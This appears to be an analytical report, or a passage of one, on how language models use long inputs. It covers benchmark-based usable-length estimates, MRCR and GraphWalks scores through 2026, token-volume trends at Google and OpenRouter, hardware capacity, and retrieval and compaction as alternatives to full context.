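| Date in 2025 | Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Length at 80% accuracy (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Experimental, 03-25 | 122,505 |
| 9 April | Preview, 03-25 | 13,643 |
| 6 May | Preview, 05-06 | 25,747 |
| 5 June | Preview, 06-05 | 876,930 |

The first two versions have the same date in their names and were probably the same model, but their lengths differ by a factor of nine. The last version's length is 34 times that of the version from a month earlier. It is hard to believe that Google's model lost most of its ability to use long inputs in April and gained back many times as much by June.

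Removing the June entry lowers the fitted growth from 2,900-fold to about 1,500-fold a year. The record would then be 141,892 tokens, set by a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the rise since September 2024 would be only 21-fold.

Removing the ten earliest models instead has the opposite effect, raising the rate to about 200,000-fold a year. That figure is absurd, but it comes from the same method and most of the same data. As in the context-window data, the ten models qualify automatically, even though two of them have lengths below 80 tokens.

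Much of this instability comes from the formula for L₈₀. In the example above, a model that lost one percentage point per doubling instead of two would reach 80% after ten doublings, at about 8 million tokens instead of 256,000. A modest improvement in accuracy on long inputs would appear as a 32-fold increase in usable length. As a model improves, its line flattens and its L₈₀ becomes more sensitive to small changes in the scores.

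The formula can also turn steady progress into exponential growth. If every score of that same model rose by two points a month, its L₈₀ would double every month. The model really would handle twice as much input at 80% accuracy each month, but its accuracy at any given length would rise only linearly and could not exceed 100%.

Another problem is that the larger of the two lengths dominates the average. A model with an L₈₀ of 1.7 million tokens on one test and 50,000 on the other gets an average of 875,000, although its score on the second test falls below 80% at a much shorter length. On the story test, any L₈₀ above 192,000 tokens is also an extrapolation, because no story is longer than that. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimates are less reliable for the few models that still scored above 80% at that length.

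Part of the growth came from letting models reason for longer before answering. Epoch AI lists some models twice, once with "8k" added to the name, which apparently means the model could use up to 8,000 tokens for reasoning.

| Model | Standard entry (tokens) | "8k" entry (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2,341 | 11,250 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2,530 | 10,562 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2,611 | 13,533 |
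| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18,442 | 141,892 |

The "8k" entries are four to eight times as long, with the same context window. OpenAI's two releases of April 2025 show a similar pattern. GPT-4.1 has a window of a million tokens and an L₈₀ of 2,434, while the reasoning model o3 has a window one-fifth the size and an L₈₀ of 125,941.

The choice of the two-needle test matters most. Epoch AI chose it because more models had scores for it and the scores were more spread out. On the eight-needle version, even the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens. Its usable length is therefore 877,000 tokens on the two-needle test but 8,000 on the eight-needle test.

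### Independent leaderboards

In 2025, the developers' own results were hard to compare. Mai and Attia found that companies had used different versions of MRCR and of the basic needle test. Google used an internal version of MRCR that outsiders could not obtain, and Meta did not specify which needle test it gave Llama 4. Mai and Attia therefore ran the same five tasks on models from five companies, with inputs of up to 128,000 words, or roughly 170,000 tokens.

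GPT-4.1 had the best average, but its scores varied widely between tasks. It correctly answered 97% of multiple-choice questions about novels, 88% of questions that needed one passage and 70% of questions that needed several. It scored 0.214 on MRCR, where the best score of any model was 0.256, from Writer's Palmyra X5.

The questions about novels may have been easier than they look. The task replaces the main characters' names so that a model can't answer from memory of the book, but one of the sample passages still mentions InGen, the company in *Jurassic Park*. A model trained on the book might recognize it from that name.

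A model's rank on these long-input tasks closely matched its rank on a leaderboard of general ability, with a correlation of 0.90. Context window size was a poor predictor of scores. Llama 4 Scout had a lower average than GPT-4.1, despite a window ten times as large. Better long-input scores may therefore partly reflect models that are better overall, including at short tasks.

The best models available that year did better on MRCR than these low scores suggest. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* lists GPT-5 at 0.952 on the two-needle version at 128,000 tokens, against an average of 0.528 for the nine models listed. Those figures come from the developers, and Mai and Attia did not test GPT-5.

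Two other independent sources add less to the series. Context Arena, which supplied Epoch AI's MRCR data, runs MRCR on many companies' models under the same conditions. Artificial Analysis has updated MLCR-AA, its test of medical reasoning over long inputs, so older and newer scores may not be comparable.

### MRCR scores in 2026

*Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all adopted eight needles as their standard by 2026. However, it says that scores from different sources on MRCR v2, the current version of the test, are not directly comparable, partly because companies let their models reason for different amounts of time.

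OpenAI's scores for its own models come closest to a fair comparison over time. The table gives eight-needle scores for four of these models, released between March and September 2026. The first two columns come from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, as reproduced by CodingFleet, and the other two come from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. A dash means neither source gives a score.

| Input length (tokens) | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
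|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000–8,000 | 97.3% | 98.1% | – | – |
| 8,000–16,000 | 91.4% | 93.0% | – | – |
| 32,000–64,000 | 90.5% | 90.0% | – | – |
| 64,000–128,000 | 86.0% | 83.1% | – | – |
| 128,000–256,000 | 79.3% | 87.5% | – | – |
| 256,000–512,000 | 57.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000–1 million | 36.6% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 score nearly the same on inputs up to 128,000 tokens, but GPT-5.5 scores far higher on longer ones. This is good evidence that OpenAI improved the use of long inputs in particular, since a general improvement should have raised scores on shorter inputs too.

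Small differences between the scores mean little. GPT-5.5, for example, scored higher at 128,000–256,000 tokens than at half that length, which is probably noise. GPT-5.6 Sol scored no higher than GPT-5.5 on the longest inputs, so not every release brought progress at every length.

GPT-5.4's scores also show that a test limited to shorter inputs can miss a sharp decline. The model scored 79.3% on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, but its score fell by more than half as the maximum length doubled twice, to about 1 million. The published results for its predecessor, GPT-5.2, end at 256,000 tokens. AIGazine reported that GPT-5.2 kept its accuracy across all the lengths tested, but it might have declined in the same way on slightly longer inputs.

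Usable length depends on the accuracy required, and so does its growth. The next table is based on the longest input on which each model reached a given score, and on the assumption that GPT-6 Astra does at least as well on short inputs as on long ones.

| Score required | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8,000 | 8,000 | at least 1 million |
| 90% | 64,000 | 64,000 | at least 1 million |
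| 80% | 128,000 | 512,000 | at least 1 million |
| 70% | 256,000 | at least 1 million | at least 1 million |

How much usable length grew between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra depends on the test score a user needs, so no single growth rate describes it. Usable length grew more than a hundredfold at a required score of 95% and at least doubled at 80%. The test cannot measure any growth at 70%, because GPT-5.5 already reached that score on the longest inputs.

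Anthropic's scores are harder to put in order. Latent Space reported the 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens, which observers at the time called a new high. AIGazine reported that earlier Claude models had scored around 18.5%. BestHub's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* gives 65.1% for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Claude Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6, but its reported score is much lower. CodingFleet's copy of OpenAI's table lists Opus 4.7 at 32.2% on inputs above 512,000 tokens and 59.2% on inputs of 128,000–256,000 tokens. Opus 4.7 may really have been worse at this task, or the two models' results may come from different settings. Opus 4.6's 78.3% and Opus 4.7's 32.2% should not be read as a trend until someone tests both models in the same way.

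In the same table, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 84.9% at 128,000–256,000 tokens and 26.3% above 512,000. BestHub quotes a Context Arena score of 25.9% for the model at a million tokens, so an independent test and a developer's table agree closely in this case. In June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens. Google's usable length on the eight-needle test therefore grew about 32-fold in roughly nine months, while its context window stayed the same size.

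GPT-6 Astra's results led Willison to suggest that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting difficulties with long inputs. That seems right for MRCR, where the average shortfall from a perfect score on the longest inputs fell from 63 points with GPT-5.4 to under 4 with GPT-6 Astra, in about six months. The comparison does not include GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, which are all newer than the models in it.

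### GraphWalks scores in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives GraphWalks scores for three Claude models and GPT-5.5. Mythos 5 has the same parameters as Fable 5 but fewer safety restrictions.

| Version and input length | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 256,000 tokens | 99.96% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 90.1% |
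| Parents, 1 million | 97.5% | 95.5% | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| BFS, 256,000 tokens | 91.1% | 85.7% | 85.9% | 73.7% |
| BFS, 1 million | 79.4% | 74.3% | 68.1% | 45.4% |

Every model does worse at a million tokens than at 256,000. Every model also does worse on BFS than on parents, so following a chain of links through a long input still seems harder than collecting scattered facts from it. The network is also larger at a million tokens, so length alone does not explain the drop.

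The Claude models' lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than it looks. Anthropic changed the scoring to give a model full marks for correctly answering that no nodes qualify, while the published formula gives zero. It also reworded the BFS question to ask for nodes at exactly the given distance. The GPT-5.5 scores come from OpenAI's announcement and may not reflect these changes. Outsiders can't repeat the Claude tests at a million tokens because the problems are slightly too long for Anthropic's public API.

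The comparison among the Claude models is fairer because Anthropic ran all three with the same scoring and averaged five trials. Mythos 5 scored 5 points higher than Opus 4.8 on BFS at 256,000 tokens and 11 points higher at a million. OpenAI's models also improved more on the longer inputs in MRCR.

The companies also rank differently on the two tests. On MRCR above 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 scored 74.0% and Opus 4.7 scored 32.2%. On BFS at a million tokens, GPT-5.5 scored 45.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 68.1%. The versions of Opus and the settings differ, but the reversal is large. A customer who picked a model by its MRCR score could easily get the worse one for tracing dependencies through a large codebase.

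Anthropic's GraphWalks series then ends. The only test in the long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, is ProgramBench, which gives an agent a finished program and its documentation and requires it to write code that behaves the same way. In June, Anthropic had listed ProgramBench among the coding tests, separately from long context.

Anthropic says it chose ProgramBench because the work fills up to a million tokens and resembles what customers do. The test is more realistic than a list of hexadecimal names, but it is a much weaker measure of how well a model handles long inputs. A model can also lose points by simply misunderstanding the program, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two problems.

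The results are also too close together to show a trend. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports scores of 87.6% for that model, 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Opus 5.

### An exponential or a ceiling

On the eight-needle test, the best usable length at 80% rose from 8,000 tokens in June 2025 to somewhat less than a million in March 2026, if Anthropic's score for Opus 4.6 is comparable with Context Arena's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is about a hundredfold increase in nine months, or several hundredfold a year, which is within Epoch AI's wide interval. OpenAI's models reached similar lengths later; GPT-5.5, released by June 2026, reached 512,000 tokens, 64 times Gemini 2.5 Pro's length a year earlier.

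Epoch AI was right that usable length was growing faster than context windows. But two or three data points are too few to distinguish exponential growth from any other steep rise, and the trend could not have continued for long. The fitted line was at about 71,000 tokens in June 2025 and rising 2,900-fold a year. At that rate, it would have passed a million tokens in October 2025 and reached 11 billion by now, far more than any model accepts.

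The scores therefore fit a rise towards a ceiling better than continued exponential growth. Usable length on MRCR has caught up with the advertised window, and since March 2026 most of the visible progress has been in accuracy at a fixed length, which cannot exceed 100%. The ceiling comes partly from the test and partly from the window, so a harder test or much longer windows would make room for growth again.

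The BFS test still leaves room for improvement. Mythos 5 scored 91.1% at 256,000 tokens and 79.4% at a million, so someone who needs 90% accuracy on this kind of problem can rely on only about a quarter of the window.

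## How much text deployed models process

Most requests to language models use a very small part of the context window. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to over 300 models. In late 2025 the average request had just over 6,000 tokens of input, or 0.6% of a million-token window, and the average answer was about 400 tokens. But the total amount of text processed has grown several-fold each year, while the main developers' context windows have stayed near a million tokens.

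### How long requests are

Requests are getting longer. The average input on OpenRouter grew about fourfold in under two years, from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to about 6,000, or 2.2-fold a year. In the same study, the average input and output combined rose from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025, or about 1.6-fold a year. The two series are slightly inconsistent, since a request's total length can't be smaller than its input, but both show far less than the 30-fold growth that Epoch AI found for context windows.

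Programming accounts for most of the increase. Coding requests routinely had more than 20,000 tokens of input and were three to four times as long as general-purpose ones. The length of other requests hardly changed. Programming's share of all tokens rose from about 11% in early 2025 to over 50% in November. These figures suggest that 15% to 25% of requests contained half of the text.

The researchers could not read the requests, so they relied on a classifier that OpenRouter ran on about 0.25% of them, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. Labels were consistent only from May 2025, so the 11% figure for early 2025 is less certain than the later one.

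An average is also a poor guide to the longest requests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips, provides better evidence on those. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a hardware test based on 393 sessions in which the firm's staff used Claude Code. The table shows how long the requests were when the test replayed those sessions on an open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Share of requests | Input no longer than | Output no longer than |
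|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88,000 tokens | 413 tokens |
| 90% | 272,000 tokens | 2,200 tokens |
| 95% | 404,000 tokens | 3,700 tokens |
| 99% | 675,000 tokens | 8,600 tokens |

The median input is about 15 times OpenRouter's average. Long context windows are useful to these programmers, since 10% of their requests were longer than 272,000 tokens. But only 1% were longer than 675,000, so few came close to the million-token limit. The sample comes from a single firm of heavy users, and the exact lengths vary between runs. On another model, MiniMax M3, the longest 10% of requests had at least 317,000 tokens.

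OpenRouter's more recent data also suggest that long requests now account for most of the text. The company counted about 4.5 billion requests in its 10,000-token length band in the week beginning 19 October 2026. If that band covers requests of up to 10,000 tokens, those requests contained at most 45 trillion tokens, while the ten busiest models alone processed 121 trillion in roughly the same week.

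### Total tokens processed

Google has published the most useful series of totals. Its systems processed 980 trillion tokens in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total*. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* reported 1,300 trillion a month by October. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* gives 3,200 trillion for May 2026, across Google's consumer and developer products.

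| Period | Change in monthly tokens | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| June to October 2025 | 980 trillion to 1.3 quadrillion | 2.3-fold |
| October 2025 to May 2026 | 1.3 to 3.2 quadrillion | 4.7-fold |
| June 2025 to May 2026 | 980 trillion to 3.2 quadrillion | 3.6-fold |
| May 2025 to May 2026 | under 490 trillion to 3.2 quadrillion | over 6.5-fold |

Growth was fast but not steady. Measuring from May 2025 instead of June almost doubles the annual growth rate, because Google's total more than doubled between those two months. Earlier growth was faster. *At GTC 2026, Jensen Huang declared* puts the rise from 2024 to late 2025 at about 134-fold, which is more than 11-fold a year even if the rise took two full years.

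Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens processed was growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. The Google estimate looks somewhat high, because it would mean that the company processed only about 320 trillion tokens in May 2025 and then tripled that total in a month.

Other companies publish less, and they count different things.

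| What the figure covers | Date | Tokens per month |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure | March 2025 | 50 trillion |
| OpenAI's programming interface | Late 2025 | about 260 trillion |
| Google's programming interface | Late 2025 | about 430 trillion |
| Meta's own employees | By May 2026 | 60 trillion |
| Ten busiest models on OpenRouter | October 2026 | about 440 trillion |

The Azure figure was five times that of a year earlier. The OpenAI figure is based on a daily total of 8.6 trillion tokens given in *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a post that announced the OpenRouter study.

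Companies also choose which figures to announce, and a growth rate can depend heavily on that choice. Tunguz (2026) calculated that use of Google's programming interface grew 52-fold in a year. Google said it rose from 7 billion to 10 billion tokens a minute in a quarter, which is about 4.2-fold when annualized. Either growth slowed sharply during 2025 or the figure from a year earlier measured something else.

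Only estimates exist for the number of tokens processed worldwide. Epoch AI quotes an estimate from the newsletter Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 13 quadrillion a month. SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage* reports that OpenRouter expected to process 28 trillion tokens in a week in June 2026 and put its share of the world total at roughly 1%. That would make the total about 12 quadrillion a month, close to the first estimate.

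OpenRouter's token volume has grown much faster than Google's. It handled just over a trillion tokens a day in December 2025 and at least 17 trillion a day in late October 2026, or roughly 20-fold growth a year. Some of that growth probably reflects customers who moved from other services or used the free models it offers, so it's a poor guide to growth worldwide.

### Agents and repeated text

Agents, which work through a task in many steps, account for most of the growth on OpenRouter. According to *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026), people last used more tokens than agents on 6 February 2026. By 10 August, agents were using 7.3 trillion tokens and people 1.4 trillion. Agents' use had grown 14-fold over six months, and people's 2.8-fold. The article calls the August totals weekly, but they match OpenRouter's other figures only if they are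 daily.

OpenRouter estimates the split between agents and people from seven signals in customers' behaviour, but does not publish how it weights them. One program, Hermes Agent, produced about a fifth of the agent traffic.

Much of the text that agents process is repeated. Suppose a coding agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 1,000 more. After 80 steps it has sent the model about 4.8 million tokens. The last request includes everything from the earlier ones but contains only 99,000 tokens, so about 98% of the total is repetition.

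About 70% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter were cached input, which providers don't have to compute again. In the sessions from SemiAnalysis, over 95% of input was cached. Agents on OpenRouter used five times as many tokens as people, but at a typical discount of 90% for cached input, their bills would have been only about twice as large.

Repetition also helps explain the figure for Meta. Sixty trillion tokens a month among 85,000 employees is about 24 million tokens per person per day, more than twice what someone reads in a year at 30,000 tokens a day. No employee could have supplied that much new material every day. Most of the tokens presumably came from software resending its own history to the model.

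Some of the text is waste. For example, an agent may repeat a failed step many times when it should stop, and each attempt adds to the total. The Decoder similarly criticized Google's totals, saying they mostly reflect computing effort rather than practical value.

### Tokens compared with chips

Hardware supply has grown more slowly than most of the token totals. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

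Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* adds up different chips by comparing each one's peak number of 8-bit operations per second with that of Nvidia's H100. The 2.5-fold rate is for new sales, not the total stock of chips, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate.

If tokens grow tenfold in a year and computing power grows 2.5-fold, each token must on average use a quarter as much computing power as before, unless providers started using idle chips or moved some from training models to serving them. Google's tokens grew 3.6-fold, which would require a reduction of about 30% per token if its supply of chips grew at the same rate as the world's.

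Smaller models can easily produce such savings. A model that uses a tenth as many parameters can process about ten times as much short text on the same chips. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* describes customers moving easier tasks to cheaper models, which cut OpenRouter's revenue per token by about 60%. A cheaper model may also be as good as an older, larger one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

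Better software also lets the same chip process more text. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than writing them one by one. Epoch AI estimates that this increases a system's output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Caching helps even more with agents. If 95% of an 88,000-token request is in the cache, the model runs prefill on only 4,400 tokens, although all 88,000 count towards the total.

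Longer requests have the opposite effect. Epoch AI estimated how much text the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could process with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. For this estimate, it assumed that each request produces 1,000 tokens of output and uses no cached input.

| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output together |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 180 billion |
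| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

Making the input 16 times as long reduces the number of answers to one-fortieth. The total amount of text processed also falls by almost two-thirds, because attention takes more computation per token as the input grows.

Longer reasoning increases the number of tokens even when the number of questions stays the same. The Decoder cites a measurement by Artificial Analysis that Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor. The same question would therefore add about 17 times as much text to Google's total with the newer model. Better answers may justify the extra tokens, but the token count doesn't measure answer quality.

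In May 2026 Epoch AI compared tenfold growth in demand with 3.4-fold growth in the capacity to serve a fixed model, and concluded that a shortage of computing power was probably near. It noted that Anthropic had already reduced customers' allowances at peak hours. Most of the risk of a shortage came from coding agents' long requests. If every programmer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The Blackwell chips could supply only 500 million a second at the longest input length.

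That demand was hypothetical, however. The estimated world total at the time was about 5 billion tokens a second, input and output together, well below the 65 billion in the table. The comparison probably overstates capacity, since many commercial models are larger than Kimi K2.6, but it suggests that actual traffic could grow faster than the chip supply for some time.

Growth in raw computing power may also understate how quickly capacity for agents is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The higher figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter a great deal when a model has to reread a large KV cache for every token it writes. By that measure, hardware has kept up with Google's growth since June 2025, but not with a tenfold rise.

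### What developers choose as defaults

The length of a request depends on both the user and the software around the model. Codex replaces a session's history with a summary before the session reaches 272,000 tokens, about a quarter of what the GPT-5.6 models accept. Claude Code lets all the Claude 5 models use a million tokens by default.

OpenAI chose the lower limit deliberately. Epoch AI notes that the company described avoiding bloated contexts as a key aim for Codex, and that senior employees publicly advised against raising the default. Epoch AI suggests OpenAI may think that programmers rarely need a million tokens, or that the savings outweigh any loss of quality.

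Cost seems to be a large part of the explanation, as the Codex limit coincides with the point at which OpenAI starts to charge more for long prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy did not collapse just above the limit, at least on the eight-needle MRCR test, where it scored 91.5% with inputs of between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. Long sessions also slow OpenAI's models down more. On a straight-line fit, another 10,000 tokens at a million tokens add about 0.32 seconds to Sol's response time, compared with 0.13 seconds for Claude Sonnet 5.

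Anthropic therefore has less reason to keep sessions short. Epoch AI argues that it may become economical to let an agent keep its history in the context window if processing time grows in proportion to context length, but that separate memory systems and frequent compaction make more sense if it grows with the square of the length. Anthropic still uses compaction in Claude Cowork, well before the window is full.

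In the SemiAnalysis sessions, a limit of 272,000 tokens would have affected one request in ten, and those requests contained at least 19% of all the input. Most requests would have fitted under either company's default. The exceptions came from the longest sessions, where a summary would replace the most history and so could leave out the most.

Users of chat products may not know which limit applies. Google advertises a context window of up to a million tokens, or 1,500 pages, for paying users of its Gemini app. *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, 2026) reported complaints that the app lost instructions and code from earlier in the same conversation. One user estimated that it could accept a huge file at first but then kept only about 16,000 tokens of the conversation, or 25 to 30 messages.

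That estimate comes from a single post on X, and the other complaints came from a few people on Reddit. Some of them found that Google's AI Studio, a tool for developers, provided the full window, which suggests that the app, not the model, was responsible. Google had not answered Simons's questions when the article appeared. The app may have been dropping old messages to save memory, or it may have kept them all while the model failed to use them.

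## Long inputs compared with search, summaries and notes

Most requests fill only a small part of the context window, but the best argument for longer inputs is that they might let models do work they can't do yet. Someone who has spent six months in a job knows which reports matter, which customers complain and which shortcuts fail. A language model starts each request without this knowledge unless it is in the input. If the input could hold a record of those six months, the model might learn the job without retraining.

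Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in the essay *Situational Awareness*, which called artificial general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Aschenbrenner used the term "unhobbling" for changes that unlock abilities a model already has. *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1* lists larger context windows as one example, along with web search and prompts that make a model write out its reasoning. On this view, a capable model could learn a job by reading old files and messages, much as a new employee does.

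Google already offered a million-token context window when the essay appeared. Whether that is enough depends on how much text a job produces.

### Learning a job from its record

Epoch AI worked out the argument in more detail. Models can already learn from examples in their input, and reasoning models sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes. If those corrections stayed in the context, the model could apply them to later problems without anyone having to change its parameters or decide in advance which parts of the record to keep.

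For screen recordings, Epoch AI assumes 250 tokens per image and two images a second, or 500 tokens a second. For text, it assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours a day at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute. The thinking adds 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens, and Epoch AI rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day.

| Tokens | Screen recording | Reading and thought |
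|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33 minutes | 10 days |
| 10 million | 5.6 hours | 100 days |
| 35 million | 19 hours | about a year |
| 10 billion | 231 days | 274 years |

The figure of 231 days, which Epoch AI gives as eight months, assumes continuous recording. Someone who recorded eight hours a day, five days a week, would need more than two and a half years to fill 10 billion tokens. An eight-hour day takes 14.4 million tokens as images but only 100,000 as text.

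Even the text would be expensive to use with current models. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5, so reading a year of text would cost $350, and reading 10 billion tokens would cost $100,000. With a 90% discount for cached input, each later question would still cost about $35 for the year of text or $10,000 for the 10 billion tokens. A model built like Llama 3.1 70B would also need 11.5 TB for the KV cache of the year of text, more than the combined memory of 140 H100 chips.

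Epoch AI expects long inputs to help with training as well. If a model chooses a research direction, months may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good. The model therefore needs many long attempts to have any successes to learn from. But researchers must then wait just as long to find out whether a new training method works. Noam Brown, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI quotes, considers this delay the strongest argument for expecting slow progress.

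The main objection to learning from a record is that much skill is hard to put into words. A written account of how an experienced editor shortens a paragraph leaves out most of what the editor knows. Epoch AI accepts that a text summary loses detail, but replies that tokens can also represent images and sound. Developers might also train a KV cache directly, so that it holds more knowledge than a summary could. A model could also go through recent records while idle and find connections between them, which is called sleep-time compute.

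A model can also have a record in its input without learning from it. In Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business, some models start making bad decisions and lose large sums well before the context window is full. In long chats, models can keep returning to earlier mistakes so much that users prefer to start again. Epoch AI proposes more training on long tasks, which has already improved how models use their inputs. The MRCR scores from 2026 support this proposal for finding passages, but avoiding a past mistake is harder than finding the passage about it.

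Two of Epoch AI's replies also weaken the case for very long inputs. One is that a model could condense its records into notes while idle, and the other is that a smaller, trained KV cache could replace the records. If either method works well, the model may not need months of raw text in its input.

### Ways to give a model less to read

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) offers a notation for the alternatives. Here x is the complete record, and Π(x) is the part the model reads at a given step. With a full input, Π(x) = x. Retrieval, compaction and sliding windows are different choices of Π.

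Suppose a company's email archive contains five million tokens, and a manager asks why a contract with a supplier ended. With retrieval, software finds 20 messages that seem relevant and gives the model only those. With compaction, the model reads the archive in parts, keeps a running summary and answers from the summary. With note files, the model writes facts to files as it reads and opens the right file when it gets the question. With a recursive method, the model writes a program that searches the archive and passes promising parts to further copies of the model, which return only their answers.

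Each method can miss relevant information. Retrieval may miss a message that refers to the supplier only as "our friends in Leeds". A summary written before anyone asked about the contract may leave out the one complaint that mattered.

### Retrieval

*DYCP* (Choi, Zhang and Choi, 2026) compares retrieval with full input on the same long conversations. Its software scores each earlier exchange for relevance to the new question, standardizes the scores and subtracts 0.6 from each. It then selects the run of consecutive exchanges with the highest total, and repeats this until the best remaining run totals less than 1. If five exchanges score −0.9, 1.2, −0.3, 0.8 and −1.1 after the subtraction, it keeps the middle three, which total 1.7. The exchange at −0.3 is kept because it connects two relevant ones.

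The table gives results for LoCoMo, a set of ten conversations that average 25,750 tokens. The researchers asked 50 questions about each, and GPT-4 marked the answers out of 100. The delay is the time to first token.

| Model | Score, full input | Score, retrieval | Delay, full input | Delay, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 83.3 | 2.3 s | 1.1 s |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.2 | 83.1 | 5.5 s | 1.5 s |
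| GPT-4.1 | 92.1 | 91.5 | 2.4 s | 1.0 s |
| Claude 4.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 5.3 s | 1.9 s |

Retrieval improved the older models' answers considerably, but the newer models did about as well with the full conversation as with retrieval. GPT-4o's score on full input fell sharply in conversations of more than 300 turns, while GPT-4.1's did not. On two other sets of conversations, retrieval still raised Claude 4.0's score by about three points but made almost no difference to GPT-4.1's.

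Retrieval was still faster and used 4,982 tokens per question, about a fifth as many. At GPT-4.1's price, the input cost 1 cent instead of 5. This comparison leaves out caching. A provider can cache a growing conversation, but retrieval puts different text in front of every question. With a 90% discount on cached tokens, the full conversation's 25,750 tokens would cost as much as 2,575 new ones, roughly half the cost of the retrieved text. For conversations of this length, sending everything may now be simpler and cheaper.

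For much longer inputs, retrieval can save memory on the chip. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) builds retrieval into the attention operation without retraining the model. The software keeps the last 8,192 tokens in the usual way and moves the keys and values of older tokens to the computer's main memory. It also indexes rare words, which are those with an estimated probability below about one in three million, based on a running count of word frequencies.

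Before the model reads a question, the software looks up the rare words in it and loads the sentences around them into a reserved area of 16,384 tokens. If the model writes another rare word while answering, the software fetches the sentences for that word too, and the model rereads the question with the new sentences present.

| Test | Model | Input (tokens) | Full attention | Word index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
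| Finding one code | Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Finding one code | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 million | does not fit | 100% |
| Code that takes two steps to find | Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 92% | 92% |
| Code that takes two steps to find | Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 91% | 66% |
| RULER, all 13 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| RULER, all 13 tasks | Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 75.5 | 67.8 |
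| RULER, following a chain of variables | Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 82.2 | 62.0 |

At 128,000 tokens, the system read the input 1.85 times as fast as the unmodified software and wrote its answers at least 1.65 times as fast. The cache on the chip stayed at about 25,000 tokens regardless of the document's length. The method moves the rest of the cache to cheaper, ordinary memory without shrinking it, which takes about 130 GB per million tokens.

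An index of words can't find a passage that the question only describes, and these models usually can't either with full attention when the input is long. From a description alone, Llama 3.1 70B found 98.8% of codes about 1,000 tokens back but none of 82 codes in an input of 128,000 tokens. It found 77 of the 82 when the question used the same word as the passage. Telling the 8-billion-parameter Llama to name the described thing first raised its score with full attention from 13 correct answers out of 81 to 61. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so full attention may have a clearer advantage with current ones.

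### Programs that let a model search its own input

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored the user's text as a variable in a Python program instead of putting it in the model's context window. The main model first receives only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing the rest. It then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and send pieces to other copies of the model. The results stay in variables, and only short extracts from the program's output enter the main model's context.

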